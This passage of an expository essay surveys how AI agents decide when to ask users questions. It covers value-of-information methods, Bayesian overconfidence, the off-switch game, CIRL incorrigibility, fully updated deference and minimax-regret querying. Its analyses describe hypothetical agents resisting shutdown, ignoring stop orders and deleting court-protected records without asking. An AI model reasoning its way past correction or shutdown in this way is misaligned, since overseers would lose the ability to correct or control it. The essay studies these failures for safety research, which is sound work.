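Two systems from 2026 support this defence in practice. Dong and colleagues published theirs in January, and in one of their medical cases the rule corrected a fairly confident mistake. After nine questions, the model was 90% confident that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped there, with the wrong diagnosis. But a correct diagnosis earned 10 points and each question lost only 0.05, so the VOI agent estimated the value of asking at 0.70 and continued. It stopped after the thirteenth question with the correct diagnosis, constipation.

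The agent could do this only because it still had some doubt. No question can be worth more than the expected regret of answering now, which here is 10 points times the probability the agent assigns to being wrong. An agent more than 99.5% sure of irritable bowel syndrome would have valued every question below 0.05 and stopped asking.

The method also did well when the agent had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. With 0.01 points deducted per question, it scored 0.35 with an average of 1.5 questions, against 0.32 for the best fixed number of questions. It did worse with larger deductions. In one set of guessing games with 0.20 points deducted per question, it finished at −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities that asks only when a question's value exceeds the deduction should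 not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the computed values were probably too high.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues designed the second system, REVOIR, for requests that could mean several things (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, September 2026). In their question-answering test, a language model writes up to five guesses about what the user means. It scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then the scores are scaled to add up to 1 and used as probabilities. The model also writes five candidate questions. For each question and each guessed meaning, it simulates the user's reply, revises its guesses, drafts an answer and rates it. REVOIR uses the best question if that question's value, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of answering at once.

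This test used ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored up to 0.553 out of 1, asking 5.6 questions on average. A variant that valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, whether or not this improved the answer, scored 0.540. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a tuned level scored 0.522, and one that answered immediately scored 0.495. Even an agent that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. A majority vote over 20 samples from an ordinary reasoning agent scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but the model processed more than three times as much text.

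In the other test, a simulated household robot makes breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. The table shows the results for users whose preferences were not among the examples given to the agent.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Agent trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
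| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with complete profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR with separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with separate preferences and examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The three REVOIR rows support the defence of VOI because all three use the same query rule. In the first, the agent spread its belief over six complete profiles of what the user might like. In the second, it gave each possible preference its own probability, which allowed for far more combinations. The share of preferences satisfied rose by 16.5 percentage points, but the second agent also rated its plans somewhat differently, so the wider beliefs may not account for the whole gain.

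The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet REVOIR stopped after about two questions. The agent that knew the preferences satisfied 9.5 percentage points more of them. REVOIR considers only a few questions and looks one step ahead, but the gap suggests that further questions were worth more than REVOIR estimated.

Neither study deliberately left the truth out of the agent's beliefs. In the guessing games, the right answer was always on the agent's list. REVOIR generates its own guesses, which can miss the user's real meaning, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a different mismatch. Their simulated users gave a fifth of the questions evasive replies such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's model of users did not allow for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when it had only one chance to answer.

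The breakfast test comes closer. The best version of REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the user's preferences when the examples included those preferences, and 56.0% when they didn't. The drop is small, but a new user may well want much the same things as the users in the examples.

### Never assigning zero

The simplest way to widen an agent's beliefs is to give everything that could be true a probability above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The rule matters because an agent that starts at zero can't change its mind, even when the user warns it.

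But any probability above zero satisfies the rule. An agent that puts the danger at one in a million complies, yet it values the question about the folder at 0.001 points and deletes without asking.

A designer could instead set a minimum probability for each danger, but the minimums add up. In the folder example, 0.1% looks like a natural minimum because the agent asks once it puts the danger at that level. If the agent knows of ten separate dangers, each of which would lose 1,000 points, their minimums total 1%, which is enough to stop it from deleting any folder without checking first. With a thousand such dangers, the total would be 100%.

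Cromwell's rule helps an agent more when it is already receiving data. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) sets out the classic results, which David Freedman proved in the 1960s. An agent estimating the bias of a coin cannot give a positive probability to every number from 0 to 1, because there are too many, but it can give a positive probability to every range of numbers, however narrow. If it does, its beliefs will almost certainly converge on the true bias, whatever that is. The same holds for a die or anything else with a finite number of possible outcomes.

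The guarantee does not hold when the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, as with the number of complaints a company might receive in a day. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about such a process, one true and one false, an agent can start with a positive probability for every range around the true one and still become more and more certain of the false one. Some starting probabilities avoid this, but the designer has to choose them carefully.

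### A catch-all for what the agent has not thought of

Neither Cromwell's rule nor a minimum probability helps with a danger the agent never lists. Suppose a court has ordered the company to keep the records, and the agent has never heard of such orders. The agent could reserve 1% of its probability for "something I have not thought of", a catch-all hypothesis that covers everything missing from its list. Its hypothesis space would then include the truth.

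But to value a question, the agent also has to know how bad deletion would be if the catch-all were true. Leaving other dangers aside, if it assumes that deletion would lose 1,000 points in half of these unimagined cases, asking is worth about 5 points and the agent asks. If it assumes the same loss in only one case in 20, asking is worth 0.5 points and the agent deletes the folder, though it has no evidence for either assumption.

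The agent also has to ask the right question. If it asks whether another copy exists, the user can truthfully say yes, and the agent deletes records that the court wanted kept. If it asks a more open question, such as whether there is any reason to keep the folder, the user might mention the court order. But to put a value on that question, the agent has to predict the possible replies.

Dong and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing only questions with a fixed set of answers. REVOIR can ask open questions, but it simulates replies only from users who intend one of the meanings it has already generated. The chance that a reply will reveal a new meaning therefore adds nothing to the value it computes.

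Surprising evidence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose the agent sees something that had only a 0.1% chance under its ordinary hypotheses. If the chance was 10% under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises from 1% to about 50%. If it was 0.01%, the catch-all's probability falls to about 0.1%. "Something I have not thought of" is too vague for the agent to tell which figure is right.

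Once the user mentions the court order, the agent has to add it to its hypotheses. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for doing this, called reverse Bayesianism, in which the old probabilities shrink but keep the same ratios. If the agent gave its two old hypotheses 96% and 4% and now gives the court order 10%, the old ones fall to 86.4% and 3.6%. The agent has to choose the 10% itself, because the rule doesn't set it.

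The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change too, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. For example, an agent that realises for the first time that companies switch backup providers may need to reconsider how likely it is that a copy exists.

Both views concern what an agent should believe after it discovers a new possibility, but the agent must decide beforehand whether to ask. REVOIR can add new guesses after each reply, so it may recover from a missing meaning, but only if it asks a question for some other reason.

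### Doubting the model itself

An agent could also keep its model and add a probability that the model is wrong. Suppose the model puts the danger at 0.01%, and the agent thinks the danger would be 5% if the model were wrong. If it gives a 10% probability to the model being wrong, its overall estimate of the danger is

$$0.9 \times 0.01\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.509\%$$

The question is then worth about 5.1 points, and the agent asks. If it gives only a 1% probability to the model being wrong, the estimate drops to about 0.06%, the question is worth 0.6 points, and the agent deletes the folder. The agent asks only if it gives at least a 1.8% probability to its model being wrong.

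This works if the agent doubts its model enough, but the amount of doubt is also the agent's own estimate. An agent that is too sure of its backups may be just as sure of the model it uses to assess them. Adding a third level, for doubt about the doubt, only adds another of the agent's own estimates.

When the agent makes a choice, it also averages over the levels to get a single probability that deletion will do harm, and it uses that probability to calculate the value of asking the question. An agent that arrives at 0.01% after considering every way its model could be wrong will behave exactly like one that arrives at 0.01% without considering them.

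A record of past mistakes could provide a better figure. If staff checked 1,000 of the agent's confident judgements and found 50 wrong, the designer would have good reason to set the doubt at about 5%. But someone would have to make those checks even though the agent calculated that they had no value.

### Certainty about the long run

A Bayesian agent can also doubt itself only to a limited extent. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it snows on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the standard rules, is certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

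Belot uses a simple version of this result. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of snow for the next day, then sees whether it snows. The days fall into two groups, those with a forecast of at least 50% and those with a lower one. The forecaster must be certain that, over time, the average forecast in each group will match the share of days in that group on which it snows.

The agent that expected a coin to land heads either 50% or 90% of the time shows how such certainty can be mistaken. Its forecasts would settle on the right figure if either hypothesis were true, so the agent is certain from the start that they will. But the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The forecasts settle at 50% and stay ten percentage points too low forever, an outcome the agent had given zero probability.

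Belot argues that results like Dawid's force a kind of arrogance on Bayesians. In Belot's main example, an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and must judge whether the string eventually settles into a repeating pattern. No finite number of digits can decide this, because a pattern could always begin or break down later. Suppose the agent stays open-minded, so that further digits could always move its probability for a repeating pattern above or below 50%. Someone could show it digits that push the probability above 50%, follow them with digits that push it below, and repeat this forever, so that the agent never settles on an answer.

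Belot proves that most strings have this effect on an open-minded agent, using "most" in a topological sense that compares the sizes of sets without using probabilities. Yet the agent gives these strings a total probability of zero. It could move some probability onto the strings that have this effect, but infinitely many others would then have it instead.

In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Elga replies that Bayesians can drop countable additivity, one of the assumptions behind these theorems. Countable additivity requires the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities to equal the sum of their individual probabilities. This rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, because the tickets' equal chances must total one, but they add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the Bayesian approach, thought that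 a reasonable person could believe in such a lottery, so he required additivity only for finite lists. Elga shows that an agent whose probabilities meet only this weaker requirement can doubt that its beliefs will converge to the truth.

Cisewski and colleagues (2018) instead object to using topology as the standard. They take Belot to mean that an agent should never be certain of something topologically small. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, agree that this demand would be unreasonable. Anyone who knows a coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will approach 50%, but the set of sequences in which this happens is topologically small. Cisewski and colleagues showed that in a topologically typical sequence, the share of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%.

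Nielsen and Stewart think Belot needs only a weaker claim, that an agent may sometimes doubt it will reach the truth. They extend Elga's reply to show that agents with the looser kind of probabilities can have this doubt in a very wide range of cases. They prove that for any ordinary set of starting probabilities, there is a looser set that gives the same probability to every finite run of data but gives a positive probability to failure wherever the set of failures is topologically large.

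Their proof also implies that this sort of modesty need not affect which questions an agent asks. An agent deciding about a folder needs probabilities only for finite events, such as the user's next reply or the loss of these records. Two agents that agree on all those probabilities will put the same value on every question, even if one doubts that it will ever converge to the truth and the other is certain it will.

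Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They consider an agent that gives a positive probability to being deceived, which they define as growing certain of something false. If the data are bound to make the agent certain one way or the other, it cannot tell a true certainty from a false one, and it acts on both in the same way. Its earlier admission that it might be deceived does not affect its decisions. For example, an agent may admit that it could one day be wrongly certain about its backups, but once it is, it will still compute a value of zero for asking about them.

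## The case for making the agent uncertain about its goal

So far the agent at the server has had fixed utilities and has doubted only facts, such as whether another copy of the records existed. Some researchers want the agent to be uncertain about its utilities too. It would aim to do what the user wants without being sure what that is, so it would have a reason to treat the user's objections as evidence about its goal.

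Uncertainty about its goal could help an agent with dangers it has never listed. An agent that has never heard of court orders cannot ask about one, but if it has some doubt about whether the user would approve, it can announce that it is about to delete the folder and wait for a yes or no. A user who knows about the order will say no, and the agent doesn't need to understand why.

### The off-switch game

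Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. Almost any goal gives a robot a reason to stay on, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. In their model, the robot has a plan and three choices:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human
- announce the plan and wait, so that the human can either let it go ahead or switch the robot off
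- switch itself off.

Let $U$ be the plan's utility to the human, and let switching the robot off have utility 0. The human knows $U$ but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot's goal is to maximize $U$, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$.

The robot's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is what it expects from waiting minus what it expects from the better of its other two choices. If the human always decides correctly, this is

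$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is the expected gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected loss it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never expects to lose by waiting. It expects to gain whenever it gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero.

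The robot must also treat the human's decision as evidence about $U$. If it models the human's use of the switch as a random event unrelated to $U$, it never expects to do better by waiting than by choosing for itself.

### How the incentive shrinks

Suppose the agent at the server knows that the folder holds the only copy of the records, but not whether the user still wants them. Deleting the folder gains 10 points if the user no longer wants the records and loses 100 if the user does. The agent thinks there is a 6% chance that the user still wants them.

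If the agent deletes the folder at once, it expects 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4 points. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits and the user always decides correctly, the deletion goes ahead only when the user wants it, so the agent expects 0.94 × 10 = 9.4 points. Its incentive to wait is therefore 9.4 − 3.4 = 6 points. The table shows how these values change as the agent becomes more certain that the user has finished with the records.

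| Agent's probability that the user wants the records | Delete at once | Wait for the user | Incentive to wait | Incentive if the user errs one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −12 | 8 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 6% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the basic game, waiting loses no points, so even the agent that sees only a 0.1% chance that the user wants the records waits for a reliable user. If an interruption loses 1 point, that agent deletes the folder without asking, however many users in this position want their records. It relies on its own estimate of what the user wants, which can be as wrong as its beliefs about the backups.

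Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution. The robot's incentive to wait falls towards zero as the distribution narrows, and it also falls as the plan's expected utility rises.

### When the human can be wrong

The last column of the table is for a user who gives the wrong answer one time in 20. The agent at 0.1% now expects to lose by waiting, even though waiting itself carries no penalty. It believes the user is far more likely to block a good deletion by mistake than to stop a bad one.

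An agent is sometimes right not to let a user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent applies the same reasoning to every user.

For normally distributed beliefs, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

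Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises with the plan's utility, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's expected gain from the human being more likely to approve good plans than bad ones. The second is the loss it would expect if the human overruled it at random. As the robot's variance shrinks to zero, the gain disappears, leaving only the loss.

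*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. It showed that the robot's choice depends on five numbers, all of them the robot's own estimates: the probability that the plan is good, the plan's average utility if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot facing a fallible human keeps its off switch only if it has some uncertainty, and leaves open how far this depends on the robot's starting beliefs.

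Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy hint of what the human wants. The robot produced the most value when the variance of its belief matched that of the correct Bayesian belief. Past a certain point, more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A designer who makes the robot more uncertain therefore has to know roughly how uncertain it should be.

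A human who reasons perfectly may still know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows which of two versions of an operating system the computer runs, while the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. If the AI always waits for approval, the best possible average payoff is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which can crash the computer, the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing the user is therefore not in itself a sign of error.

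The robot also has to interpret what the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the human wants requires a block to the side, while the other shape allows a block either to the side or on top. A robot that assumes the human is building as if alone therefore considers the side move only twice as likely under the right shape as under the wrong one. If it starts with a 30% probability on the right shape, it ends up at 46% and builds the wrong one.

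A robot that starts with more than two-thirds of its probability on the wrong shape will build that shape whatever the human does next. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the human can correct the robot if it instead treats each of the human's moves as a deliberate signal. The right shape was among the robot's hypotheses from the start, so a human can have trouble correcting even a robot whose hypothesis space contains the truth.

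### A sign error that doubt does not catch

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants by observing and interacting with them. A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested whether uncertainty about the goal still makes a robot corrigible when its programmers have made a mistake.

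In Carey's first game, the robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 point and a risky plan worth $2 - 52\theta$. The number $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The human recommends a plan, then the robot chooses. In 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

| | True value of the risky plan | Value according to the faulty robot |
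|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot thinks the risky plan is worth more than 1 point in either case, so it chooses that plan whatever the human recommends. This loses 50 points in half of the games with a faulty robot, or 5% of all games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of games can contribute at most 1.45, so the human loses points on average however well they play.

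The second game adds a chance to order the robot to stop after it has started on the risky plan. Stopping yields 0, but the faulty robot thinks that carrying on yields at least 2, so it ignores the order. The average payoff is still negative.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to stop whenever it is told to. The human can now recommend the safe plan and order a stop if the robot starts on the risky one anyway. A working robot follows the recommendation and gains 1 point, while a faulty one obeys the stop order and gains 0. The game's expected value is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

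The faulty robot is uncertain about its goal and has the right probabilities for $\theta$. But the risky plan is good under every goal it considers, so it assigns zero probability to $U$ being negative. The formula for a human who always decides correctly therefore gives it zero incentive to wait. Carey's robot also allows for occasional human error, which gives it a slight reason to ignore the order.

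The earlier theorem assumes that the human's true utility is drawn from the distribution the robot believes in. The sign error breaks that assumption, so the robot's updated belief about what the human wants is wrong, and Carey notes that it will not converge on the truth. The theorem still correctly describes what the robot expects to gain by waiting, but that expectation no longer matches what the human would gain.

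Carey argues that relying on uncertainty alone would require a robot that was uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Milli and colleagues proposed a test for detecting a wrong model, but it can also fail if the programmers have made a different mistake. Carey would instead add a small module, simple enough to verify, that watches for a stop command and overrides the rest of the system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, with separate safety objectives that the agent must satisfy before it considers its task reward.

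A hard-coded stop, like a lock on deletions, makes the agent obey an objection but gives it no new reason to ask. In Carey's game, the human is already watching when the robot starts the risky plan, but a user who learns of a deletion only afterward cannot use the stop command to prevent it.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that can learn about its goal may also stop deferring because it thinks it has learned all it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It raised this as an objection to the approach of Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

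Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a deliberately absurd example. An AI has three theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI therefore rules out blue paperclips, but cannot tell whether humans want red paperclips or yellow staples.

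Suppose that, whichever of the two theories is right, humans left to themselves would achieve 60% of what the AI could achieve if it knew the answer. The AI can guess now, which it expects to yield 50%, or let the human switch it off, which yields 60%. It can also stay on, find out which theory is right and then act on it, which yields 100%. This third option is the best by the AI's own standards, although humans want none of the three.

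In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky argues that the AI will stop learning about its goal, while still uncertain about it, once further information is worth less than what the AI must give up to get it. This is the ordinary VOI rule applied to the AI's goal, and the AI computes the value from the beliefs that might be wrong. Yudkowsky adds that the AI can predict that it will reach this point, so well before then it has a reason to protect itself from being switched off.

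Longer interactions can create a similar incentive without any error in the robot's beliefs. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible plans. If the human responds to the first plan by telling the robot to switch off, the robot learns that this plan is bad. The second plan might still be good, and 99 rounds remain, so the robot skips a turn instead of switching off. The problem goes away in this example if the human can also reply "wait", because the robot can then take an order to switch off as a sign that neither plan is worth pursuing.

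### Whether the objection is a separate one

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal zero probability. On this view, fully updated deference is the same problem as a misspecified prior, meaning wrong starting beliefs.

The argument for this view starts with a robot that refuses to switch off because it expects to serve people better by staying on. People have no reason to want it off if it is right, and if it is wrong, the error to fix is in its beliefs about people. A robot with the true goal among its hypotheses and an accurate model of how people reveal their goals would keep asking for as long as the answers were worth having. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly argues that a robot can learn from irrational people if it knows exactly how they are irrational, and that trouble arises when its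 model of them or its prior over their values is wrong.

Russell also thinks a near miss would be tolerable, because a robot whose goal was 0.1% off would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would miss by much more.

Many researchers who work on corrigibility could accept Russell's diagnosis and still reject the approach. They expect the prior to be wrong, or expect that no amount of data will fully show what people want, and they hoped a corrigible system would remain safe anyway. Uncertainty about the goal can't keep the system safe in those cases if it works only when the prior is good enough to lead to the right answer.

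On a more hopeful view, an AI is a long way from having learned all it can, and research on how people form and express their preferences could keep improving the prior in the meantime. In a narrow task, though, an agent may reach that point quickly. Suppose the agent at the server starts out treating every rate of objection to deletions as equally likely, then sees its user approve 500 deletions in a row. It now estimates a 1 in 502 chance that the user will object to the next one. If an unwanted deletion loses 100 points, the agent values asking at about 0.2 points and deletes the folder without asking, even if this is the folder the court ordered the company to keep.

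## The case for valuing questions by possible regret

In most of the failures described so far, an agent goes ahead without asking because it considers the danger too unlikely to matter. One remedy is to leave the agent's probabilities out of the decision. The agent lists what could be true, works out how much it could regret each option, and chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This criterion is called minimax regret, and researchers usually trace it to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as a criterion for someone unwilling to commit to prior probabilities.

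### The largest regret of each option

For the folder with the higher stakes, deleting the only copy loses 1,000 points, deleting it when another copy exists gains 10, and asking a fully reliable user loses 1.

| | Regret if another copy exists | Regret if this is the only copy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave the folder alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

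The table doesn't include the agent's probability of danger, so the agent asks the user regardless of whether that probability is 5%, one in 10,000 or zero, as long as the danger is on its list. It also acts on the answer, because the reply removes one of the table's two columns and there is no prior belief to overcome. A Bayesian agent that starts with a probability of zero deletes the folder whatever the user says.

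The agent doesn't always ask. If an interruption lost 12 points, it would leave the folder alone. It could do slightly better by deleting one folder in 101 at random and leaving the rest, which would reduce its largest expected regret from 10 to 9.9. The answer is also worth at most 9.9 points to a VOI agent, and it is worth that much when the VOI agent puts the probability of danger at about 1%. The two figures match because of a general result about such problems. In effect, an agent that minimises its largest regret behaves like a VOI agent with whatever probability of danger makes the question most valuable.

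The agent still has to estimate how far it can trust the user. Suppose that when no copy exists, the user wrongly says there is one in one out of 20 cases. The largest expected regret of asking and then obeying is now 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51, so the agent leaves the folder alone instead.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), admitted that the criterion has no general defence. He imagined an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Someone following the criterion would flip a coin to choose a side, though almost anyone at the time would have bet against it. He thought the criterion was reasonable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the other options risk. He expected this to happen often, because the loss from making an observation is usually unrelated to how much depends on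 it. Asking about a folder fits this case well, since the interruption loses 1 point however valuable the records are.

In one of Savage's examples, the criterion favors getting information even at a loss. A person faces three coins, which are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess which kind the odd one is. A wrong guess loses 8 points, and looking at one coin loses 1. Without looking, the person does best by guessing at random, which has an expected regret of 4. If the person instead looks at a coin chosen at random and guesses that the odd one is of the other kind, the guess is wrong only when the coin they saw is the odd one, so the expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.7. The person should therefore look, and doesn't need a view on which mixture of coins is more likely.

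### The most a doubtful agent would pay

Someone who suspects that their model is wrong has a further difficulty. To work out the VOI of a better model, they need to know how likely each alternative is, and they have only the model they doubt to tell them. Eilat and Eliaz (2025), in *Rational Misspecification*, use regret to put a limit on what such a person would pay:

$$R^{*} = \sup_{g \in G}\left[\max_{a} E_{g}\,U(a) - E_{g}\,U(a_0)\right]$$

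Here $a_0$ is the action the person plans to take, $G$ is the set of models consistent with what they already know, and $E_g\,U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ if model $g$ is right. Each model in $G$ gives a gap between the expected utility of the best action under that model and that of $a_0$, and $R^{*}$ is the largest of these gaps.

The person doesn't know which model the new information would support, and could combine the possible regrets in many ways, such as averaging them or concentrating on the worst few. Eilat and Eliaz assume only that the combined figure is no larger than the worst single regret. A person will therefore refuse information that costs more than $R^{*}$, however they combine the regrets, and Eilat and Eliaz call such a person rationally misspecified. If the information costs less, the person may or may not buy it.

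Requiring models to fit what the person knows can change the limit a lot. Suppose the agent at the server knows that 0.4% of all folders are only copies, a rate low enough for it to delete the folders. It could ask for separate figures for two departments that own equal numbers of folders. The two figures must average 0.4%, so neither can be above 0.8%. Deleting remains the better choice in both, so the limit is zero. If the overall rate is 0.9%, one department's rate could be as high as 1.8%. Keeping that department's folders would then save about 8.2 points each, so the limit is about 4.1 points per folder across both departments.

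Eilat and Eliaz find that the most a player will pay for more information in a simple game is zero. One action always pays 2, and the other, riskier action pays 3 or 1, depending on what the opponent does. The player tries each action once, and can then pay to try both again and choose by their average payoffs. If the risky action paid 3 the first time, its average after a second try will be 3 or 2. If it paid 1, its average will be 2 or 1. The second try can't give the player a reason to switch in either case, so the player won't pay for it.

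In the equilibrium that Eilat and Eliaz study, this does no harm, because both actions pay 2 on average. But suppose the risky action paid 3 nine times out of ten. A player whose first try paid 1 would still put no value on a second try, and would give up an average of 0.8 points per round. Two more tries could raise the observed average to 7/3 and change the player's mind, but the player considers only one try at a time.

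The limit is positive in another application, about a dietary supplement that has no effect on health. Unhealthy people who don't take it have an abnormal level of a chemical in their blood, and everyone else has a normal level. People wrongly conclude that the supplement improves health by correcting the chemical. Suppose good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.3. In equilibrium, two-thirds of people take it. They would pay up to 0.3 to learn the truth, which is what they would save. Those who don't take it would pay up to 0.45, because as far as they know it could be doing other people a lot of good, even though the truth would only confirm their choice.

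If advisers can serve fewer than a third of the population, all the advice goes to people who don't need it, so the largest possible regret can be a poor guide to a question's true value. It can also be far too high. If the agent plans to delete the folder and accepts that the folder might be the only copy, its limit is 1,000 points, yet it could leave the folder alone and regret at most 10. Eilat and Eliaz acknowledge that the offer of information may itself lead someone to choose a safer action, which makes the information worth less than the limit.

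### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that knows little about what a person wants may have hundreds of questions it could ask. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used regret to choose among them. A Markov decision process models a task with many steps by specifying the possible states, the actions available in each, the chance of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. Their agent knows every part of this model except the rewards, for which it has only upper and lower bounds.

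The agent looks for the policy, or plan of action for every state, with the smallest largest regret:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\max_{g}\;\left(r \cdot g - r \cdot f\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the bounds. The vectors $f$ and $g$ record how often two policies take each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps, so $r \cdot f$ is the total reward that policy $f$ earns. The program finds the best policy against a short list of rival policies and rewards. It then searches for the rival and rewards for which this policy falls furthest short of the rival, adds them to the list and repeats. It stops when it can't find a worse case.

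The program then asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain reward is at least 5. The most effective method tested picks a reward that is very uncertain and that often matters to either the chosen policy or its strongest rival. The program asks whether that reward is at least the midpoint between its bounds, so either answer halves the uncertainty.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. After fewer than 100 questions on average, the program found a policy that it could prove was optimal. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, and needed the rest to show that no other policy could be much better. By the end, the gaps between the bounds still added up to 68% of their original total. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only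 12% of the 900 rewards.

Like VOI, this method reduces the number of questions by ignoring facts that wouldn't change the decision. It also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities. If the largest regret is 3 points and the true rewards lie within the bounds, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 3 points.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, applied the idea to robots that learn how people want them to move. The robot shows the user two paths and asks which is better. It picks two paths that would each be a serious mistake if the user wanted the other. The method was tested only with simulated users. In a driving task with many features to learn about, its average error was close to zero after eight questions. A rival method, which chose questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences, still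 had a median error of about 5% after ten. On a simpler driving task, the two methods did about equally well, but the regret questions were easier to answer. The simulated users chose correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the rival method.

A robot can also damage things that its user never mentioned. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a robot's surroundings into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot treats this last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise. In the paper's main example, the robot has to reach a switch quickly, and the fastest route would dirty a carpet.

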